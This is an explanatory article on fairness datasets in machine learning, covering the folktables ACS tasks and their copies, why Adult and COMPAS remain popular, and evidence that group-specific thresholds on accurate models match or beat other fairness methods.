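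The row numbers in the processed data did not match those in the original table because folktables renumbers the remaining rows after filtering people out. If the original table lists a child first and a nurse second, and the filter removes the child, the nurse becomes the first row of the processed data. Looking up the first row in the original table then returns the child's record instead of the nurse's.

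No error message appeared, but Osei noticed the problem because the incomes had almost no correlation with education or hours worked, both of which should go with higher pay. The solution was to run the package's own filter on the original table and take the incomes from the result before the rows are renumbered. The expected correlations then returned in the data for both California and Texas.

The standard arrays are not affected, because their rows always match each other. Studies that add data from the original table, such as survey weights, are at risk. A mistake with weights would be harder to notice than one with incomes, because a researcher would not expect to see a strong correlation. The safest approach is to attach extra columns before the rows are renumbered.

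### Copies in other toolkits

Because there are restrictions on redistributing the original files, Ding and colleagues provide a program that downloads the data. Others have since uploaded finished tables, mostly of ACSIncome, and these copies differ from the original task.

The most widely available copy is on OpenML, a public collection of datasets. *ACSIncome* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2022), dataset number 43137, covers only 2018. It adds a column for the state and gives income in dollars, from $104 to $1,423,000, so users have to set their own threshold. Because it stores all 12 columns as numbers, software will treat even occupation and birthplace as quantities by default. OpenML has other uploads of the same table under the same name, so a paper that uses one should give its dataset number.

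Fairlearn, a popular Python toolkit for fairness research, offers the 2018 data through OpenML, and users can load it with a single command. Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* explains that income stays in dollars so users can choose any threshold. This is an improvement on Adult, but it means "ACSIncome from Fairlearn" does not by itself identify a prediction task.

Further versions cover other needs:

- The R package *folk* reproduces the original tasks and lets users define new ones. Wood labels it experimental.
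- The version of ACSTravelTime from DataResponsibly covers 2014 to 2018. Users can keep the blanks or put them in a category of their own, which avoids the problem with −1.
- The package fairml-datasets includes ready-made variants such as a small version of ACSIncome.
- Hugging Face's *folktables-acs-income*, uploaded by a user of that site, has about 9.8 million rows from several years, already divided into training and test data. Its description is mostly blank.

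A fixed copy is useful because everyone who uses it has the same rows. But most copies contain only one task and often only one year, so they lack the variety that made the ACS data an improvement on Adult.

### The package in 2026

Folktables has changed little since its release. Version 0.0.11 came out in August 2021 and version 0.0.12 in February 2023, according to piwheels' *folktables* page. Version 0.0.12 was still the latest on PyPI's *folktables* page in February 2026. The code is under the MIT license, and the Census Bureau's terms apply to the data.

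The original tasks cover the years up to 2018, and most of them need changes to work with later files. In 2019, the survey replaced the column for household relationships with a new one that uses different codes. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *acs relshipp to relp* converts the new codes back to the old ones. The column for means of transport also has a new name in later files, which affects ACSTravelTime. ACSPublicCoverage is the only one of the five tasks that uses neither column.

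Many researchers still use the 2018 data. Osei's study does, and so does *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026), which predicts incomes in California. Both papers appeared in October 2026, when the 2024 records were already available. Using 2018 makes results easier to compare with earlier work and avoids the changes in the codes. But it means the standard data describes the labor market before the pandemic, when far fewer people worked from home.

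## Why do fairness researchers keep using census data?

Fairness researchers use census data partly for what it contains and partly because earlier researchers used it. "Census data" here includes surveys that census offices run between censuses, such as the CPS and ACS. Both reasons apply to Adult, so studying Adult alone can't show which matters more. COMPAS and German Credit help separate the two reasons because they are the next most popular fairness datasets and neither comes from a census.

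### How often the same datasets return

Fabris and colleagues counted the datasets used in fairness articles from 2014 to June 2021. They searched seven conferences and a series of specialist workshops. Two of the conferences were devoted to fairness and ethics in computing, and the others to machine learning, data mining and computer vision. The researchers kept articles whose titles contained strings such as "fair", "bias", "discriminat" or "equal". Two team members checked the results by hand and discarded articles that used these words in another sense, such as work on selection bias that ignored protected attributes. In the remaining 558 articles, they found 226 datasets used to train, test or audit an algorithm. More than 100 of the datasets appeared in only one article, and just nine appeared in ten or more.

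Two other surveys are narrower. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 324 papers that tested methods for making classifiers fairer, and *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* covers 95 studies of fairness in software. The table shows how many papers in each survey used each dataset.

| Dataset | Fairness articles, 2014–2021 (558) | Papers on fairer classifiers (324) | Software fairness studies (95) |
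|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 (21%) | 249 (77%) | 48 (51%) |
| COMPAS | 81 (15%) | 166 (51%) | 30 (32%) |
| German Credit | 35 (6%) | 97 (30%) | 37 (39%) |
| Communities and Crime | 26 (5%) | 42 (13%) | not listed |
| Bank Marketing | 19 (3%) | 38 (12%) | 27 (28%) |
| Dutch census | 7 or fewer | 16 (5%) | not listed |
| ACS tasks | not yet available | 3 (1%) | not listed |

Adult's share is much lower in the first column because Fabris and colleagues counted all fairness research, including work on faces, text and recommendations, where a table of incomes is no use. For classifiers that predict facts about people from tables, 77% is a better estimate.

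Some of the less popular datasets also come from censuses. Communities and Crime combines 1990 US census figures with police and FBI data, according to *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025). Fabris and colleagues also list data from the Dutch and Indian censuses, records from the 1990 US census, and household data on poverty in Colombia and Costa Rica. Another is Census-Income (KDD), a larger dataset related to Adult, which Ding and colleagues used to help trace Adult's source.

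The Dutch data come from an official census, describe individuals and record sex, yet the papers on fairer classifiers used Adult more than 15 times as often. If researchers were mainly drawn to data because it came from a census, the difference should be far smaller. So until 2021, their habit was to use Adult in particular rather than census data in general.

### Use since 2021

The survey's count of three papers using the ACS tasks is weak evidence of how popular the tasks became, because folktables was less than a year old when the survey appeared. The software mapping, published in December 2025, is better evidence. The ACS is not among its nine most common datasets, the least common of which was used in only five studies.

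Elsewhere, researchers have adopted the ACS tasks more readily. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses only ACSIncome and Adult, and describes both as standard. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) and *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* both use ACSIncome, Adult and COMPAS. Other recent papers, including *FairSplit* (2026) and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), use Adult but not the ACS.

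*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) has the widest selection, with 36 datasets from the FairGround collection. Nine of them come wholly or partly from censuses: Adult, the Dutch data, two versions of Communities and Crime, and small versions of the five ACS tasks. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) introduced FairGround, and 10 of the collection's 44 datasets are ACS tasks or subsets of them.

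These papers are examples, so they can't show how common each dataset is overall. But apart from the 36-dataset study, the ones that use the ACS use only the income task, which of the five ACS tasks is most like Adult.

### How the habit began

Adult was a familiar dataset before anyone used it to study fairness. The UCI repository, which hosts it, dates from 1987, when shared benchmark datasets were still new in machine learning. Ding and colleagues, who traced Adult's path into fairness research, reported that by 2021 it was the second most popular of the repository's more than 500 datasets.

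In 2008, Pedreschi and colleagues used German Credit in an early paper on discrimination. The earliest fairness paper using Adult that Ding and colleagues could find was published a year later by Calders and colleagues, who chose Adult partly for its sensitive attributes. German Credit has only 1,000 rows, about a fiftieth as many as Adult, which may be why fairness researchers came to use Adult more.

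In 2013, Zemel and colleagues introduced learning fair representations, the preprocessing method from the threshold experiment described earlier. Their paper was widely cited and made Adult more popular. The method also became a standard baseline that later researchers try to beat. They have a reason to start with the data that produced the published result, so a popular baseline tends to keep its dataset in use.

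The COMPAS dataset reached researchers through journalism, along with a public controversy. In 2016, Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of racial bias in a tool that courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit further crimes. Fabris and colleagues think it likely that the seminal papers and this article gave the three datasets their status, and that researchers then had an incentive to keep using them. They did not test this explanation.

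Software made the habit easier to keep. AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that IBM released in 2018, and Fairlearn both offer Adult as one of a few standard examples. They can't have started the habit, because AI Fairness 360 appeared nine years after the paper by Calders and colleagues, but there is good evidence that toolkits influence what researchers choose:

- *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing from AI Fairness 360 for the sake of reproducibility, since the toolkit supplies standard preprocessing and group labels.
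- *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) takes five datasets from the same toolkit, including Adult and COMPAS, and describes them as needing no further cleaning.
- *Where to Intervene?* limits its experiments to two outcomes and two groups, partly because AI Fairness 360 supports only these for all its methods.

The last example shows that a toolkit can affect the form of a task as well as the choice of data. Adult already fits the toolkit, while a dataset with three possible outcomes or five racial groups needs extra work first.

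### What Adult shares with COMPAS and German Credit

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | US household survey, 1994 | Court and jail records, Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | A bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 |
| Who is in it | US working population | Defendants whom the tool had scored | People who received loans, with extra bad credits |
| Label | Income above $50,000 | Back in jail for a new offense within two years | Paid every installment on time |
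| Protected attributes | Sex, race, age | Sex, race, age | Age; sex is unreliable |
| Rows | 48,842 | 11,757, or about 6,000 after common filters | 1,000 |

Fabris and colleagues credit these three datasets with the same basic merits: they come from real human activity, include protected attributes and have base rates that differ between groups.

**Protected attributes.** Census data records protected attributes such as sex, and this is a documented reason for using it, at least for the first use of Adult in 2009. Such attributes are also close to a requirement, since researchers can't measure a gap between women and men without knowing each person's sex. This rules out most datasets but doesn't explain why researchers prefer census data to others that record the same attributes.

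German Credit shows that researchers may use a dataset for fairness work even if it only appears to record a sensitive attribute. One column combines sex and marital status, but one of its codes covers single men as well as women who were married, divorced or separated, so sex can't be recovered. The original documentation made it look as if it could. Corrected documentation came out in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found that researchers kept using sex from this dataset for years afterward.

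**Free access.** Adult has an open license that lets anyone copy and adapt it with credit, as *FairSplit* notes. Many other fairness datasets are harder to get. Some student and medical records in the survey by Fabris and colleagues are private, and one dataset of online harassment is available only on request. They say limited access partly explains why so many datasets appear in only one article. Even public data can be inconvenient. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* left out two datasets because they could not be downloaded, and the full versions of the ACS tasks because they were too large.

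Ease of access therefore has a documented effect. But COMPAS and German Credit are also free, so census data has no special advantage here. The ACS is in one way less convenient than Adult, which is large enough for many purposes and can still be processed quickly on a laptop.

US mortgage records show that a dataset can be public and include sensitive attributes yet still see little use in fairness research. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report on mortgage applications, and the public files include applicants' race and sex. The files also cover real lending decisions, which Adult does not. Yet they are not among the 22 datasets that appear in at least three of the 324 papers on fairer classifiers. Size may be part of the reason, since *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* dropped these records along with the full ACS tasks. Another likely reason is that no famous early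 fairness paper made them a standard test.

**Different base rates.** Without them, the conflicts between fairness measures described earlier would mostly disappear, and a fairness method would have less to fix. *The Pokémon Theorem* gives the differences for three datasets:

| Dataset | Groups | Difference in base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men and women | 19.9 points |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 13.2 points |
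| ACSIncome, California 2018 | White and non-white people | 8.6 points |

The table shows that a court dataset, like a survey, can contain a large difference between groups. It doesn't show that Adult is more unequal than the ACS, because the groups differ from row to row. Researchers may choose datasets for their large differences, but this is conjecture. Fabris and colleagues call a large difference a merit, but researchers who explain their choice of data mostly mention popularity and convenience.

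### What a census office adds

Survey quality sets census data apart. Ding and colleagues contrast the Census Bureau's work with machine-learning datasets collected haphazardly, sometimes without consent or with poorly paid labor.

The COMPAS dataset links court records to other records by name and date of birth, and some of the matches are wrong. Its label shows whether the police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime, so it partly reflects where police patrol and whom they stop. A method that equalizes error rates on these labels may leave unequal errors about actual crimes. German Credit leaves out everyone the bank refused, so researchers can't use it to test how a model would treat them. The ACS tasks have label problems too, but the survey reaches people in every state and the Bureau repeats it every year, while COMPAS covers a single county and German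 Credit a single bank.

These advantages explain why Ding and colleagues turned to the ACS, but not why Adult became popular. Quality does not decide which datasets become popular, since COMPAS and German Credit rank second and third despite their poor quality. Researchers also could not easily judge Adult's quality, because its exact source remained unidentified for 25 years.

Popularity can even take the place of a quality check. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso and colleagues evaluate their version of Adult with FanFAIR, a tool that scores datasets. Users must specify whether the data source is of good quality. The researchers answered yes because of Adult's "popularity and consensus", and the dataset scored 100% for quality.

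### Legal and practical barriers

Another proposed cause is that organizations outside government can't easily collect or share protected attributes. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) gives two legal examples. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars most use of special categories of personal data, which include race, ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex or age. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act strictly limits what employers can ask about disability. An employer may therefore lack the information to check whether a hiring model is fair to disabled applicants.

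Some companies keep data private to protect their intellectual property. Fabris and colleagues cite hiring data from Pymetrics and records of searches about symptoms. Publishing data about people can also harm them. The COMPAS files, for example, combine criminal histories with obvious identifiers, so a particular defendant is easy to find.

A census office has legal authority to ask about race, sex and age, and for the ACS it can require an answer. It also has long experience altering records so that it can publish them with less risk to individuals. Few banks, employers or courts have all three advantages, so this is the most plausible reason to think that census data really is special.

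The barriers can lead researchers back to the same datasets. For example, some researchers develop fairness methods for situations in which the protected attribute is missing, perhaps because people prefer not to disclose it. To test such a method, they need data that includes the attribute, so that they can hide it from the method and later use it to measure the gaps. Fabris and colleagues found that most of this work uses Adult and COMPAS.

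Still, the law explains only part of what researchers do. Simson and colleagues examined 280 experiments in 142 papers, using 36 tabular datasets. Three datasets included information on disability or health, but no experiment treated it as a protected attribute. Data on socioeconomic status was more common but also went largely unused. Researchers already had this data, so a ban on collecting it can't be the reason. Simson and colleagues suggest other reasons, including the difficulty of reducing many kinds of disability to one column and a tendency to see poverty as a person's own fault.

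A census also doesn't remove every barrier. Censuses often leave out religion, and none of the 36 datasets included it. The law sometimes requires organizations to collect race and sex, as it does for the mortgage records. The legal barriers are documented, but their effect on the popularity of census data is an inference, because Simson and colleagues studied which attributes researchers use and did not ask why they chose one dataset over another.

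### The pull of familiar comparisons

Some researchers choose datasets because they are familiar. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* uses Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset because they are well-established benchmarks. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* advises researchers who want a simple comparison with existing work to consider at least Adult and COMPAS, although it also reports criticism of both. A common explanation is that reviewers expect to see results on datasets they know. The best evidence for this would be the reviews themselves or a survey of reviewers, but the papers give only researchers' reasons for their own choices, so the claim that reviewers force them to use familiar data is conjecture.

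Criticism of a popular dataset doesn't necessarily stop researchers from using it. *Representation Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether the data behind a decision matches how people describe themselves, chose German Credit partly because a survey by Fabris and colleagues had ranked it third in popularity, even though the same survey had warned about its faults. The study's other reasons included the dataset's single real-world task and manageable number of features, and it argued that the faults mattered less for its purpose.

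Familiarity explains the overall pattern better than any property of the data does. It accounts for the popularity of all three leading datasets, only one of which comes from a census office. It also fits the neglect of the Dutch census and the mortgage records, which have many of the same merits but are less well known. Survey quality and legal access matter more for the ACS tasks, because Ding and colleagues were looking for a better source. Even so, ACSIncome was easy to adopt because it resembles the dataset researchers already knew.

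### Is a shared benchmark worth having?

The main argument for a shared benchmark, as for keeping Adult, is that it lets researchers compare their results with earlier work. Researchers also don't have to negotiate for data or persuade readers that the labels make sense. A shared benchmark is also cheap, which helps students and small research groups.

In practice, results on the same dataset are often hard to compare, partly because researchers use different rows. *Bias Begins with Data* lists Adult with 32,560 rows, about two-thirds of the full dataset, while in one paper from the survey of fairer classifiers, the researchers trained on 5,000 people and tested on the other 40,222. Many papers also leave out details of their experiments. Of the 324 papers in that survey, only 232 describe how they split their data between training and testing, and only 143 report how many times they repeated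 the experiment with a new split. Simson and colleagues found that 47 of the 280 experiments they examined gave too little information for even an educated guess at which attributes the researchers had treated as protected.

Fairness metrics vary even more. The 324 papers used 109 of them, and 45% of the papers reported only one. Two papers can therefore both test on Adult without sharing a fairness metric. Researchers in other areas of machine learning use datasets to track progress over time. Fabris and colleagues know of no fairness dataset used this way, because the field has no agreed measure of success.

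Running every method under the same conditions is a more reliable way to compare them. Friedler and colleagues did this in 2019, testing four approaches on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Ricci, a small dataset used in only a handful of fairness papers. The comparison worked because one team ran every method the same way, which they could also have done with less famous data. This weakens the case for any particular benchmark, but not the case for having common data.

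Relying on a few datasets narrows fairness research. Papers on fairer classifiers use 2.7 datasets on average, and most often two. A researcher who uses two and follows the advice to include Adult and COMPAS tests on no others, which may be why the same survey recommends using at least three.

The choice of dataset also influences which questions seem natural to researchers. The most popular fairness task is to predict income, so researchers usually treat income as an outcome. Simson and colleagues point out that researchers seldom treat poverty as a possible ground for discrimination, even though several human rights agreements protect people from discrimination based on property or wealth. ACSIncome is also an income prediction task, so using it doesn't change this.

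Using COMPAS to demonstrate new methods could also mislead the public debate on criminal justice if the results are presented without the legal context. Bao and colleagues advise against it for this reason in a 2021 critique that Fabris and colleagues discuss. A misleading result about who earns more than $50,000 is less likely to affect anyone's freedom. Census data is therefore safer for routine testing, though it is less informative about courts, banks or employers.

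The effort of preparing data, at least, is no longer a strong reason to stop at two or three datasets. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* could test on 36 because FairGround had already gathered and prepared them. A researcher can keep Adult for comparison with older work, add ACSIncome for newer and larger data, and still include several datasets from outside the census.

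## Which fairness methods do best on the survey tasks?

On the ACS tasks, one of the simplest methods has the best evidence. A developer trains the most accurate model available, ignoring fairness, and then gives each group its own threshold for a positive prediction. In a comparison of 11,000 models, no other method achieved a better balance between accuracy and the equalized odds gap. This result holds only if the risk scores are good and the developer can use each person's protected attribute when making the decision.

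### The methods compared

Studies on the ACS tasks mostly compare these methods:

- **Learning fair representations (LFR)** is the preprocessing method, described earlier, that rewrites each person's features.
- **Correlation remover**, also a preprocessing method, adjusts the other features so that they no longer correlate with the protected attribute.
- **Exponentiated gradient (ExpGrad)**, the in-processing method from the threshold experiment on Adult, belongs to the "reductions" approach, so called because it reduces fair classification to a series of ordinary classification problems. In each round it reweights the records so that mistakes that widen the gap cost more. A simpler variant, grid search, tries a range of penalties and keeps the best model.
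- **FairGBM** builds the fairness constraint into gradient boosting. Each new tree reduces a combination of prediction errors and a penalty for the gap, so the developer trains one model instead of a series.
- **Group-specific thresholds**, or threshold adjustment, is a postprocessing method that leaves the model's scores alone.

### How group thresholds work

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the equalized odds criterion and a way to meet it with thresholds. Each threshold gives a group one pair of rates, a false positive rate (FPR) and a true positive rate (TPR). Lowering the threshold raises both. On a graph with the FPR along the bottom and the TPR up the side, these pairs form a curve from (0%, 0%), where nobody gets a positive prediction, to (100%, 100%), where everybody does. More informative scores give a higher curve.

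The developer can also choose at random which of two thresholds applies to each person. With a fair coin toss, the group's rates are the average of the rates at the two thresholds. Changing the odds reaches any other point on the straight line between those two points on the curve. These lines fill a region containing the combinations of rates that the developer can usefully get from the scores.

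Equalized odds requires all groups to have the same false positive rate (FPR) and true positive rate (TPR), so the shared point must lie inside the region under every group's ROC curve. The developer picks the qualifying point with the lowest total loss from errors. If one group's scores are less informative, its curve is lower and limits where the shared point can be. The other group's predictions must then be randomized to bring it below its own curve. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) criticizes the method because the resulting performance is no better than in the worst-served group and often worse. Equal opportunity is easier to meet because it requires only the same TPR, so each group can stay on its own curve without randomization.

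A developer may not need exact equality. With a tolerance r, the rates may differ slightly:

| TPR of A − TPR of B | ≤ r and | FPR of A − FPR of B | ≤ r

If all errors cost the same, the developer chooses each group's point to minimize the total number of errors:

errors = sum over groups of [FPR × number of actual negatives + (1 − TPR) × number of actual positives]

The total and the limits are linear in the rates, so this is a linear program, which software usually solves in seconds. Setting r to 0 gives strict equalized odds, and a large enough r removes the constraint.

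### A worked example

In this invented example, group A has 400 high earners among 1,000 people, and group B has 250 among 1,000. The scores allow these thresholds:

| Group and threshold | FPR | TPR | False alarms | High earners found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.9 | 0% | 20% | 0 | 80 |
| A, 0.7 | 4% | 50% | 24 | 200 |
| A, 0.5 | 10% | 70% | 60 | 280 |
| B, 0.5 | 4% | 40% | 30 | 100 |
| B, 0.3 | 20% | 64% | 150 | 160 |

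With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, the equalized odds gap is 30 points, the difference between the true positive rates.

Under strict equality, the shared point with the fewest errors is an FPR of 4% and a TPR of 40%, which are group B's existing rates. Group A can reach it if the developer randomly assigns 60% of its members to the 0.9 threshold and 40% to the 0.5 threshold:

- FPR = 0.6 × 0% + 0.4 × 10% = 4%
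- TPR = 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%

This wastes information, since a threshold of 0.7 would find 50% of group A's high earners at the same false positive rate. The gap closes only because the classifier misses another 120 high earners in group A, and group B gains nothing.

With a tolerance of 10 points, group A can use the 0.7 threshold while group B stays at 0.5, and nobody's prediction depends on chance.

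| Rule | Errors in A | Errors in B | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 180 | 180 | 82.0% | 30 points |
| Tolerance of 10 points | 224 | 180 | 79.8% | 10 points |
| Strict equality | 264 | 180 | 77.8% | 0 points |

The best point also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a high earner were twice as bad as a false alarm, the best shared point would be group B's rates at a threshold of 0.3. The classifier would then find 60 more high earners in group B, but it would also produce many more false alarms.

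### Why thresholds might be unbeatable

Hardt and colleagues proved that intervening earlier can't work better than threshold adjustment if the risk score is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it equals the true probability of a positive label given all the features, including the group. Many researchers had assumed that it would, because threshold adjustment leaves the model unchanged and so looks crude.

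Among people in one group whose score is 0.3, exactly 30% have positive labels, and nothing else in the features helps tell which ones. If another classifier marks half of these people as positive, tossing a coin for each person would find the same share of positives and produce the same share of false alarms, in expectation. Doing this for every score in every group gives a rule that uses only the score and the group but has the same error rates as the other classifier. The best rule based on scores and groups is therefore at least as good as any other classifier, however complicated, that meets the same fairness constraint.

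No real model is exactly Bayes-optimal, but Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on how much accuracy the method can lose when the score is nearly optimal. How useful that limit is in practice depends on how close real scores are to optimal.

In 2021, Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method for achieving demographic parity or equal error rates would beat threshold adjustment, applied to the best known unconstrained model, on any of their ACS datasets. They believed that a well-tuned combination of decision trees was already near the lowest possible error.

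*Retiring Adult*, the paper that introduced the survey tasks, tested only a few fairness methods. On the 2018 national income data, gradient boosting alone had an accuracy of 81.7% and a demographic parity gap of 17.7 points between white and Black people. Learning fair representations (LFR) reduced accuracy to 78.7% and still left a gap of 16.6 points. Threshold adjustment reduced accuracy to 79.2% and cut the gap to 0.3 points. It clearly beat LFR, though the size of both effects varied between states. Showing that it beats every method would take a much larger experiment.

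### The test with 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt ran that experiment in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023, revised 2024). They argued that two mistakes in earlier papers had made threshold adjustment look worse than it was.

One mistake was to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Most preprocessing and in-processing methods leave some gap, while researchers usually applied threshold adjustment with strict equality, partly because popular software offered no relaxed version. As the worked example shows, closing the last few points of a gap can reduce accuracy substantially. A method that leaves a 10-point gap may therefore look more accurate only because it closes less of the gap.

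The other mistake was comparing methods built on different models. If a new method uses gradient boosting and the thresholds come from a logistic regression, the new method may perform better because its risk scores are better, regardless of what its fairness constraint contributes.

Cruz and Hardt corrected both problems with a technique they call unprocessing, which undoes a model's fairness constraint as far as thresholds can. Their procedure for each dataset was:

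1. Use 60% of the data to train 1,000 models, some with fairness methods and some without.
2. Unprocess every model. On a separate 20% of the data, choose the group thresholds that make its decisions as accurate as possible, with no fairness constraint.
3. Select the single model with the highest accuracy after this step, ignoring fairness.
4. Take that model's scores and find the best group thresholds for each tolerance r, from 0 up to the model's own gap, in steps of one percentage point.
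5. On the remaining 20% of the data, compare the results with all 1,000 original models.

Step 2 makes little difference to an ordinary model. If scores are calibrated within each group, the most accurate threshold is the same for every group. It equals the weight given to a false positive divided by the combined weight of a false positive and a false negative, or 0.5 when the two errors count equally. For a model trained with a fairness constraint, unprocessing shows how accurate its scores would be without the constraint.

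The 1,000 models came from 20 combinations of methods. Cruz and Hardt used four standard types of model: gradient boosting, random forests (which average many decision trees), neural networks and logistic regression. They trained each type alone and with every compatible fairness method among LFR, correlation remover, ExpGrad, grid search and FairGBM. For each combination, they trained 50 models with randomly chosen settings. The settings matter because changing them can alter a model's gap even without a fairness method.

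They ran the procedure on all five ACS tasks using 2018 data, once with the four largest racial groups and once with only white and Black people. An eleventh run used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a survey of 49,075 people, to predict who used medical services at least ten times in a year. The eleven runs produced 11,000 models.

### What the test found

In all 11 runs, threshold adjustment on the selected model matched or beat every other model at every level of the equalized odds gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The evidence is strong for the ACS tasks because their datasets are large, but weaker for MEPS, where the intervals were wide enough to hide real differences.

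The comparison was also demanding because it compared a single model, selected before anyone looked at the test data, with the best of 1,000 models on that same data. Some of those 1,000 would have scored well partly by luck.

Among the other methods, ExpGrad and FairGBM had the best trade-offs, and neither was consistently better. The preprocessing methods did poorly. LFR could make the gap small, but only by losing a lot of accuracy. Using thresholds was also faster. FairGBM took only a little longer than ordinary gradient boosting, while ExpGrad and grid search took 10 to 100 times as long.

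Fairness methods can still be useful during training. Gradient boosting produced the most accurate scores on all five tasks, but on three of them (travel time, mobility and employment) the selected model had been trained with correlation remover or grid search. Cruz and Hardt conclude that these methods helped by finding better risk scores, and suggest that extra computation may be one reason. A developer who trains only ordinary models might miss some accuracy. Even so, thresholds on the selected model's scores did as well as any other way of reducing the gap.

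The gap between groups was larger when more groups were compared. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had an equalized odds gap of 38 points across four racial groups but 16 points between white and Black people. With only those two groups, the gap on the other four tasks was below 10 points before any attempt to reduce it, and below 1 point on ACSMobility and ACSEmployment. Cruz and Hardt advise against using these last two tasks to compare fairness methods on two groups, because the gap is already so small.

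These results support the 2021 conjecture for equal error rates but can't prove it. Cruz and Hardt could test only methods with working public software, which many published methods lack. Hardt is an author of the 2016 method, the 2021 conjecture and the 2023 test, so comparisons by other teams are especially useful.

### Where thresholds fail

Thresholds can fail badly when the model discards information before its output is adjusted. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues constructed an example in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) with one ordinary feature and one protected attribute, both binary. Half of all labels are positive. In one version, the protected attribute matches the label 90% of the time and the ordinary feature 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

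A classifier trained only to give accurate yes-or-no answers will ignore the ordinary feature and predict from the protected attribute, marking everyone in one group as positive and everyone in the other as negative. Its output then contains only group membership, so the only way to equalize error rates is to give both groups the same random or constant answer, which is right 50% of the time. Predicting from the ordinary feature would have been right 80% of the time, with equal error rates in both groups.

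Risk scores avoid the problem. The true probabilities of a positive label are:

| | Ordinary feature is 0 | Ordinary feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attribute is 0 | 3% | 31% |
| Protected attribute is 1 | 69% | 97% |

A threshold of 20% for the first group and 80% for the second recovers the fair classifier with 80% accuracy. The problem came from reducing the scores to yes-or-no answers too early.

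But scores don't always help. In another example from Woodworth and colleagues, the model can use only one feature. It again picks the protected attribute, so even its scores carry no other information. Real models can have milder versions of this problem if they are too simple or have too little training data. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the gap during training and correcting what remains afterward.

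Cruz and Hardt saw no such failure in their data. They think gradient boosting comes close to Bayes-optimal scores on large tables, but nobody knows the lowest possible error on the ACS tasks, so this is an inference from the results. They did not test images or text, where models work from raw data with far more features.

### Comparisons by other teams

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods on the ACS tasks, using neural networks as the underlying models. Four were preprocessing methods, five were in-processing methods, and the tenth was threshold adjustment, using the software that Cruz and Hardt released. The researchers set a limit on unfairness and reported the best performance each method achieved within it, rather than drawing a trade-off curve.

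The main results are for ACSPublicCoverage. In one test, each group's share of positive predictions had to be within a given percentage of the overall share, with sex, age and race checked separately. Without any fairness method, accuracy was 78.8%.

| Limit | Group thresholds | ExpGrad | Other eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10% | 77.5% | 49.6% | None met the limit |
| Within 30% | 78.3% | 72.3% | None met the limit |
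| Within 50% | 78.9% | 72.3% | Seven met it, with accuracies of 78.6–78.9% |

Thresholds clearly did best under the tighter limits. The comparison with ExpGrad is less informative, because ExpGrad's accuracy of 49.6% is far below the roughly 70% that comes from always guessing the most common answer. ExpGrad did much better in Cruz and Hardt's experiment, so its poor result here may come from how it worked with this neural network.

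The methods ranked differently when Defrance and colleagues evaluated scores instead of decisions. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. It was 81.2% without a fairness method and fell to about 68–70% with threshold adjustment, which returns only yes or no and so loses the order of people by score. A version of the in-processing method Fairret designed for scores stayed at 81.2% under every limit. If a caseworker will see the score and make the final decision, this kind of method is the better choice.

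Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, ran far more experiments (45,079) but compared only in-processing methods, so their results can't test the conjecture about thresholds. The results are useful to a developer who has already decided to intervene during training. HSIC, which penalizes any statistical dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute, did best overall. It worked especially well on tabular data and less well on images. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to guess the protected attribute from the first model's predictions and penalizes the first model when the second succeeds, gave erratic results, and adjusting its settings did little to control them.

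Han and colleagues also checked which datasets have gaps large and stable enough for testing. Of the five ACS tasks, they recommended only ACSIncome and ACSTravelTime, based on California's records. On ACSMobility, the demographic parity gap was under 0.2 points for both sex and race. This fits Cruz and Hardt's warning about easy tasks, but a task's suitability depends on the measure. On ACSEmployment, the gap between men and women was only 0.6 points for demographic parity but 10.8 on the benchmark's equalized odds measure.

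### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory mostly supports adjusting a good model's output. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) proves that, when predicting quantities under demographic parity, postprocessing an ordinary model that learns as efficiently as possible gives a fair model that also learns as efficiently as possible. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends postprocessing to tasks with more than two possible answers. Part of its method's error comes from the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and the rest from limited data. More accurate probabilities therefore remain the main way to improve the results.

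Tolerances also work for predictions in dollars. Wang and colleagues, who used California's 2018 records, limit how far apart the groups' predictions can be. In one version, the limit applies at every rank. Suppose the median prediction is $50,000 for men and $38,000 for women, the groups are the same size, and the limit is $5,000. The method moves the two medians to $46,500 and $41,500, and narrows the gap to $5,000 at every other rank where it is larger.

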